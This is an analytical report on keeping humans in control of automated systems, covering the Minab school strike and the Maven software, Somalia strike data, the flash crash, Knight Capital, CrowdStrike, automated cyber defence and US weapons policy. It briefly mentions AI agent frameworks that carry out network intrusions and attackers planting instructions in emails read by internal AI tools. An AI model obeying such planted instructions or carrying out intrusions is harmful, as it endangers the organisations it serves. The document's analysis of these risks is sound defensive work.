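According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, but correctly detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat,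 who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

The best-known figures on staffing come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco reported that, with Maven and about 20 people, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the Iraq war. This compares the corps's performance in exercises with the cell's performance in a real war. The corps also set itself a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target.

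If those 20 people did nothing but review, 1,000 decisions an hour would leave them 72 seconds for each. At the same rate, 2,000 people would have had two hours for each. Much of the saving in labor may come from automating clerical work, such as copying coordinates from one program to another, which is no loss, but some of the 2,000 presumably also noticed mistakes.

### The strike

Saturday is a working day in Iran, and children were in class when the first air strikes hit the country that morning. At about 11 a.m., staff at the school in Minab decided to close it and began calling parents. Missiles started landing about twenty minutes later, before many parents could get there.

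Much of what outsiders know about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it. The title overstates the findings, because the officials also blamed outdated intelligence and staff cuts. By this account, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, and the intended target was apparently the naval base next door. *When Intelligence Fails*, an earlier legal analysis from Just Security, reports that three missiles struck the compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided and had not gone astray, so they probably hit the locations they were aimed at.

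Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, traced victims by name and found at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *The Children of Minab* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives 168 dead, 110 of them students, while Bloomberg's investigation counted at least 123 children killed. Early totals changed as rescuers identified remains, and searchers never found the bodies of three children. Some counts also include people killed at the clinic and pharmacy next door. The figures based on names are more reliable.

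President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and Reuters (2026) reported that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

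### A correction that went nowhere

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed new walls between the school and the base, and separate entrances. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. An analyst could have quickly seen from public sources that children used the building.

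One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder, a technology news site that cites the Los Angeles Times. The entry in that database remained unchanged for nearly seven more years.

Commanders may also have known that their files were old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites another CNN finding that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. If these sources are right, the lost note matters less than it seems, because a general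 check of old entries could have found the error without it.

Old data can mislead people even when no AI is involved. On 7 May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out the wrong location, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target tried unsuccessfully to raise the alarm. This was the only target the CIA nominated in that war, so having too many targets cannot explain its mistake.

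### The missing staff

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and studying the risks to them in detail. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The administration also widened the categories of people and places that forces could attack and let less senior commanders authorise lethal force. Bloomberg's investigation found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. At CENTCOM, which ran the campaign in Iran, the team shrank from ten people to one, a figure also given in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

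Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Some of them may be defending their own work, but simple arithmetic supports their claim. If comparing a target's database entry with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. One person working 12 hours a day would need two weeks, while ten people working the same hours could finish in a day and a half.

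The old team had other duties and might have checked only the targets that seemed risky. A building beside a naval base, listed as part of that base, might not have seemed risky. But the check was so small that CENTCOM could have assigned it to almost anyone with access to the images.

### The pace

According to Bloomberg's investigation, an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. The United States and Israel chose when to begin, so they created most of this time pressure themselves. They had a military reason to strike many sites at once, because Iran could be expected to move its missile launchers and hide its commanders after the first explosions. That reason applies poorly to a naval compound, because its buildings could not be moved.

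The military said it struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, or about 430 a day, the same rate as in the early weeks in Gaza. After the first day, the average was below 400. Planners could have put the launchers and air defences in the first wave and held back every fixed site whose file nobody had reviewed for several years. This would have reduced the shock of the opening attack but probably had few other drawbacks.

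More time would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to look at new evidence. The CIA had ample time in 1999 and consulted several databases, but they all contained the same error.

### What people expected of the software

Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag for Minab. Palantir, Maven's maker, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Users may therefore have been relying on a check that the company did not consider its responsibility.

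This form of automation bias is easy to overlook. The machine's failure to flag a problem was enough to mislead people, even without any false output. The crews in the flight simulator experiments made the same kind of error.

The software may also have made the pace possible. Without it, CENTCOM would have needed many more people to prepare 1,000 targets so quickly, and some of them might have re-examined the compound. But the database listed the compound as a naval facility, so a smaller, slower staff could easily have put it on a first-day list by hand.

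### Which cause would have mattered alone?

| Possible cause | Could it have led to the strike without the others? | Would correcting only this have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Yes, as in Belgrade | Very probably |
| Too few civilian-harm staff | No | Perhaps, if someone had looked at a recent image |
| Fast pace | No | Only if staff had used the extra time to seek new evidence |
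| Software that raised no flag | No | Perhaps, if staff had acted on the flag |

Of the four factors, only the outdated entry could have caused this strike by itself. If the entry had been correct, a tired and hurried officer using the same software would have had no reason to attack the school, although the missiles aimed at the base could still have endangered it.

The other causes still matter. A database covering a whole country will always contain some outdated entries, and review is meant to find them before an attack. Suppose a civilian-harm officer would catch 60% of such errors, an unhurried analyst 50% and a software check 50%. If the three work independently, one error in ten gets past them all; if they consult the same database, more will. With only one check, four or five in ten get through. According to published accounts, at Minab the officer never saw the file, the analysts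 had only minutes, and the software check did not exist.

Data and staffing were also policy choices long before the war. The administration could have had Maven's speed and still kept the ten-person team and connected the analyst's tool to the main database, at a trivial cost compared with that of the campaign. Speed made those omissions more dangerous because the strikes relied on about 40 more entries every hour of the first day.

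### What is still in dispute

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both statements can be true if the software ranked an entry that people had added to the database years earlier and never corrected. Pentagon officials insist that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own.

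A language model's role is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in dispute with the Pentagon over the model's military use. No published evidence connects Claude with the choice of this building. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account in which the causes were outdated data and a fast, software-supported process, not a language model. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given how the system works, but we learn little from that without knowing what the person saw.

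The Pentagon could settle much of this. Its records should show who opened the file, how long they spent on it, when someone had last reviewed the entry, and whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon has published nothing and says the investigation is continuing.

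The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Lawyers, including Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining the evidence in November. The reported warnings about old intelligence may be the most damaging facts for the duty of precaution, because they suggest that commanders knew a check was necessary.

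### Changes after the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before an attack. Palantir says the new functions find errors "that human review missed".

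This is close to what Summers recommended, and it could make good use of reviewers' time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are outdated, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the sound ones. Staff would then have about 59 files to examine. At half an hour each, three people could finish in a ten-hour day, while checking the full list would take 500 hours of work. The software would still miss one outdated entry, and reviewers who have come to trust the flags may barely glance at it.

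A more basic weakness is that Maven cannot correct the military's main databases. If it flags a school and staff drop the target, the old entry stays until a person changes it, and the school may appear again on the next target list. The analyst's note in 2019 likewise did not lead to a corrected entry. The new checks also do not replace the lost civilian-harm staff, who could have asked questions that no one had programmed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved to make Maven a "program of record", which secures long-term funding across the armed forces.

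### Somalia before and after Maven

One mistaken strike cannot show whether Maven generally makes attacks more or less dangerous to civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examined that question in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had reported that Maven's algorithms arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, so the investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after it. The numbers come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

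| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is also statistically weak. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, and a difference of this size between the two periods would arise about one time in four or five even if the underlying risk had not changed.

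The Maven software may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets faster, but other things changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the rule that commanders must be nearly certain they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, an adviser to Somalia's new president, elected that February, said the president had given the Pentagon a "blank check" on where and when to strike. US Africa Command maintains that it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.

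The timing favours these explanations. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports the command's figures of 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Amnesty International said that the number had tripled since 2016, which implies about 16 strikes that year. Strikes therefore roughly doubled in 2017, almost entirely before Maven arrived, and rose by about a third in its first full year. Comparing strikes before and after December 2017 therefore means comparing the last year of stricter rules with much of the period under looser rules.

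The records also have limits. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces carry out attacks in Somalia and that observers may attribute another country's strike to the United States. If such errors became more common as the airspace grew more crowded, they would inflate the later count.

A 2018 strike near El Buur shows how haste can cause harm regardless of what the software does. It killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, whom the military had counted among five dead "terrorists". *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes the military's own review, which found that analysts felt "under perceived pressure" to carry out the strike as quickly as possible. The analysts disagreed about who was in the vehicle and even how many people were in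 it. Maven was in Somalia by then, but no published account establishes whether the analysts used it.

In the investigation, Shabibi names most of the policy changes and acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role in civilian harm nearly impossible to establish. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the same data also provide little evidence that Maven increased it. Palantir replied that the technology was critical to protecting civilians but offered no figures.

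A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the military has rarely said which attacks used the software. In February 2024, a CENTCOM official did say that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in the Iraqi strikes, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, said in The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* that states have a responsibility to know whether they used AI in a strike. If the Pentagon recorded AI use and review time for each attack, its own analysts could make the comparison.

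## Markets and computer networks: machines acting against machines

In Iran a commander still had to approve each attack, at least formally. Stock exchanges and computer security teams long ago began letting trading programs place orders and security software cut connections without a person approving each decision. People rely instead on limits set in advance, automatic halts, and the ability to undo mistakes.

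### The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The event began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

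- **2:32 p.m.** A fund manager started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices.
- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** These programs hold only small amounts, so they began to sell too, often to each other. The price fell by about 3%.
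- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 of them. The price dropped another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28.** The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. After the pause, the price steadied and then rose.
- **2:51.** The fund manager's program stopped selling.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If ten programs buy the same 1,000 contracts in turn within a minute, the volume is 10,000, so the selling program offers 900 more even though no new buyer wants to keep any.

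FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 sold by the fund manager. Investors adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. Traders who did not want to keep the other 30,000 resold them to one another.

The fund manager created its own time pressure. During the previous 12 months, it had made a sale at least as large, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes. A person could have set a minimum price or stopped the program, but nobody did.

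The five-second pause helped because it stopped every E-Mini trader at once, so new buy orders could arrive while no sales were pushing the price down. It was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong. A five-second delay of the kind proposed for weapons would give one reviewer time to think, but the enemy could keep acting in the meantime.

Individual shares had no equivalent pause, and many automated traders withdrew from them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 levels, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The contrast with the E-Mini suggests that its pause worked, but this is only one case, and the E-Mini's low price might soon have attracted buyers anyway.

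The cause of the fall is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini that day by spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The official findings had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. The exchange was able to stop the fall without knowing its cause.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

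Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had more time to react than the exchange but handled its emergency worse. Before trading on 1 August 2012, its staff installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders but missed the eighth. When the market opened, old code on that server kept sending orders because it did not record that they had already been filled.

Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes to fill 212 small customer orders, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

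The SEC found that before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. They had the authority to intervene and 45 minutes to do so, but they did not understand what the system was doing.

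An automatic limit could have stopped Knight Capital's orders before anyone understood the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight had a tool for monitoring risk but had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so the tool could not stop them. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's finding that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. If that total grew steadily, a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders in less than a minute and a half.

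### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes one that the SEC approved for individual shares in June 2010. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all American exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule had to cover every exchange because traders could otherwise move to one that was still open.

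These breakers acted only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt a sound market. From 2013, exchanges replaced them with price bands, which block such trades in advance. For most large companies, the band for most of the day extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

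A separate breaker covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day.

The price bands have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so halting some of those shares made it harder for traders to work out what the fund was worth. Exchanges later changed the rules for restarting trading after a halt.

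In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days. Prices fell further after each halt, which isn't surprising when the bad news is real. Members of the regulators' advisory committee had seen this limitation after the flash crash, when they thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

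A badly designed halt can cause selling. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell while they could. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms found no significant rush of this kind in March 2020, under limits that were further apart.

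Price bands also do little for a firm like Knight, which could have bought millions of unwanted shares at prices inside them. The bands protect the market, so a firm needs a limit on its own orders to protect itself.

### Why network defenders act automatically

Intruders in a computer network also leave little time for human approval. Many now use agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. These frameworks use familiar techniques but work faster and attack more targets.

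The number of attacks is uncertain. CISA would not say how many federal agencies had been breached, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September but gave no total, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

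The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01*, a guide for defenders, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer they reached. In the fastest quarter of cases another firm investigated, intruders stole data within 72 minutes. Both figures come from the firms' own cases and predate the recent rise in AI-aided attacks.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). If the alert comes five minutes after the break-in and the decision takes an hour, an average intruder will have spread 36 minutes before the decision is made.

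The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that software automatically revoke stolen login credentials and isolate affected systems, and that staff review these actions afterwards. (A presidential order requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) Isolation typically cuts a computer off from everything except the security team's tools, so that staff can examine and reconnect it.

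CISA's advice leaves more to people. The agency tells organisations to name staff who may carry out containment measures that managers have approved and tested beforehand. These staff can act without waiting for permission, but containment could still be delayed if they are asleep.

The attacker sets the pace, but defenders influence how much time they have. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. Roth recommends limiting what outsiders can reach to the minimum that people need for their work. An intruder who finds nothing useful on the first computer may need hours to get further, which leaves time for a person to decide what to do.

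### Grading actions by how easily people can undo them

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has published a framework for judging the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies this idea and draws on the American agencies' advice where that advice covers the action.

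| Action | If the action is a mistake | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | Automatic, with later review |
| Isolate one office laptop | Staff reconnect it | Automatic, with later review |
| Block an internet address | A legitimate service may stop working | Check first, unless the block is brief |
| Shut down a hospital's records system | Staff can restart it, but patients may suffer meanwhile | A named person, following a tested plan |
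| Make a payment or change records | Recovery may be slow or impossible | A person approves first |

The FBI advises checking internet addresses before blocking them, because providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used last week may now belong to a harmless service. Its advice on payments and records concerns internal AI tools that read outside material, such as emails, in which attackers can plant instructions.

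The hospital example shows why an "undo" button is not enough: reversing a command may not reverse its consequences. By the formula used earlier for the white van, if isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 and leaving an intruder on it costs $10,000, software should isolate it once the chance of an intrusion exceeds about 1%. If a mistaken shutdown would do as much harm as the attack, the threshold is 50%.

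Attackers can also exploit automatic defences. If five wrong passwords lock an account, an attacker can lock out an entire company by entering wrong passwords for every employee. Defenders therefore need to limit how many accounts or computers the software can disable without a person's approval.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more cautious than the FBI. According to Martin, Chismon argues that attackers can tell at once whether an attack has worked, while defenders often have no clear measure of success and can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. An organisation could follow both Chismon's advice and the FBI's, because Chismon is discussing AI agents that choose what to do, while the FBI recommends a few fixed responses to conditions defined in advance.

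Britain still plans to go further. Computer Weekly describes the NCSC's vision of AI agents that find and defend weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention". Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough.

### CrowdStrike: a fast update with no trial group

Security companies also send customers automatic updates so that their software can recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update. CrowdStrike's program supplied 20 pieces of data, but the update made it look for a 21st, and Windows crashed. Another program was supposed to catch such errors but missed this one because it was also faulty.

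CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed treatment, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages but sent these smaller updates to everyone at once, because customers wanted quick protection. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for an hour, which usually does little harm but could matter during a fast-spreading attack. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them.

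No one was attacking in this case, and no person needed to approve the update for each computer. A delay between updating the first group of computers and updating the rest would have let people see the damage before it spread, even if no one had foreseen this particular fault.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, uses the term "flash war" for fighting that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer describe a similar danger. They imagine two opposing swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. Each must fire within seconds of an attack or risk destruction, so the shooting could start because of a malfunction or because one swarm misidentifies sunlight as a rocket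 flame. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's beforehand.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose the two sides take turns, with one response every ten seconds, and each response is 20% stronger than the last. After 30 responses, or five minutes, the force is about 237 times the original. If each response is 20% weaker instead, the force falls to about a thousandth of the original.

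Real forces run out of ammunition, so the exchange in the first example would end in under three minutes if it began with one missile and each patrol carried 50. That would be a serious incident, but it would become a war only if other forces joined in. Software could bring them in if commanders had given it that authority. Otherwise people would decide whether to join, perhaps believing that the enemy had attacked on purpose. The danger therefore depends on both the speed of an automatic response and the number of forces that share it.

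Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game involved the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis where AI and autonomous weapons were common. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

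Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that wants to look determined might remove the human delay when a crisis is most tense. Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

The game was exploratory and cannot show how likely any of this is, since the players were people imagining future weapons. It also cannot show how much the machines added to the escalation, because people have often escalated crises without automation and RAND did not run a matching game without autonomous systems.

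### No exchange to halt the war

The flash crash shows how programs can drive each other to an outcome that nobody wanted, but the remedy does not transfer easily to war. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, has a record of every order, and can cancel trades. Most traders also want the market to keep working. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a time-out. An enemy may hide what it is doing, gain from the other side's pause, and cause deaths that cannot be reversed.

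Governments can replace some of what an exchange does. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. A call cannot interrupt a three-minute clash between drones, but it could stop leaders from sending more forces afterwards. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could face the same problem.

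The caller also needs a believable explanation. Investigators took almost five years to charge Sarao, even though they had the exchange's records. A government that wants to explain an attack as a malfunction would need to find the fault within minutes and might have to show the enemy data from its own weapons.

Limits agreed in advance would work sooner. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet crews to keep clear of each other's ships and not simulate attacks on them. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military vehicles. If armed drones had to stay 50 km apart, for instance, a person would have several minutes to examine a suspicious approach at the speed of a propeller aircraft, but less than a minute if the drones carried fast missiles. Each side could check the distance without inspecting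 the other's software.

A country can also limit its own systems without an agreement. If one side responds with 20% more force and the other with 20% less, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies down. The restrained side may lose more drones, and an enemy that attacks deliberately can exploit its restraint, as in the competition game described earlier. Such a limit therefore suits a patrol during a crisis better than a force already at war. Commanders could also cap the number of shots, after which the weapons would withdraw unless a person authorised more.

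## Rules and proposals for keeping people in control

The United States has restricted its own automated weapons since 2012, without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The latest revision, from January 2023, still governed the review of new weapons when a Senate committee drafted its own rules in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress.

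### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. A person can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon. This resembles Wood's control in advance, and it suits a ship's gun that has only seconds to fire. But without a fixed standard, it is hard to show that a given level of judgement is too low.

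Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and give operators controls they can understand. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of the previous year's defence act.

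Some weapons need no such review, including "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked would usually count as semi-autonomous, and Phalanx as a supervised defence. Maven is not a weapon, so the review process does not cover it either.

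Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that an operator can satisfy the directive by approving a recommendation after only scanning it. This is partly because the requirement applies to how the system is designed. If the screen displays the evidence and has a button for rejecting the target, the developer has allowed for human judgement, even if a quota leaves the operator no time to exercise it. Under such a rule, the software used for the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza would be hard to fault if operators could have opened the file to see more information.

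### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement. This change in wording extends the duty from what a system allows to what people do with it. The draft would also require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", though a commander can be responsible for an attack without having had time to examine it.

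The committee tried to make "appropriate" more concrete by listing requirements for a system. According to the Arms Control Association, people must be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. It must also give them adequate data for monitoring and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements are hard to apply to a drone that has lost contact with its pilot. If people must be able to supervise a weapon at all times, the requirements would exclude drones built to attack despite jamming. If people must supervise it only while the radio works, the protection ends when the pilot can no longer see the target. A drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact would comply on either reading, but it would be little use under heavy jamming.

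The record-keeping rule could be more useful. After a mistaken strike, investigators could see which data led the software to propose the target. They would also need to know how long the reviewer had the file open and what the reviewer looked at, which a record of the machine's logic would not contain.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so engineers can learn from them sooner. The repository could record events such as USS Gettysburg's second missile narrowly missing a friendly jet.

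The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts to them, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft would turn part of the earlier American pledge into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

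Much of the draft comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the draft also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly intended to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee accepted autonomous weapons in principle and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

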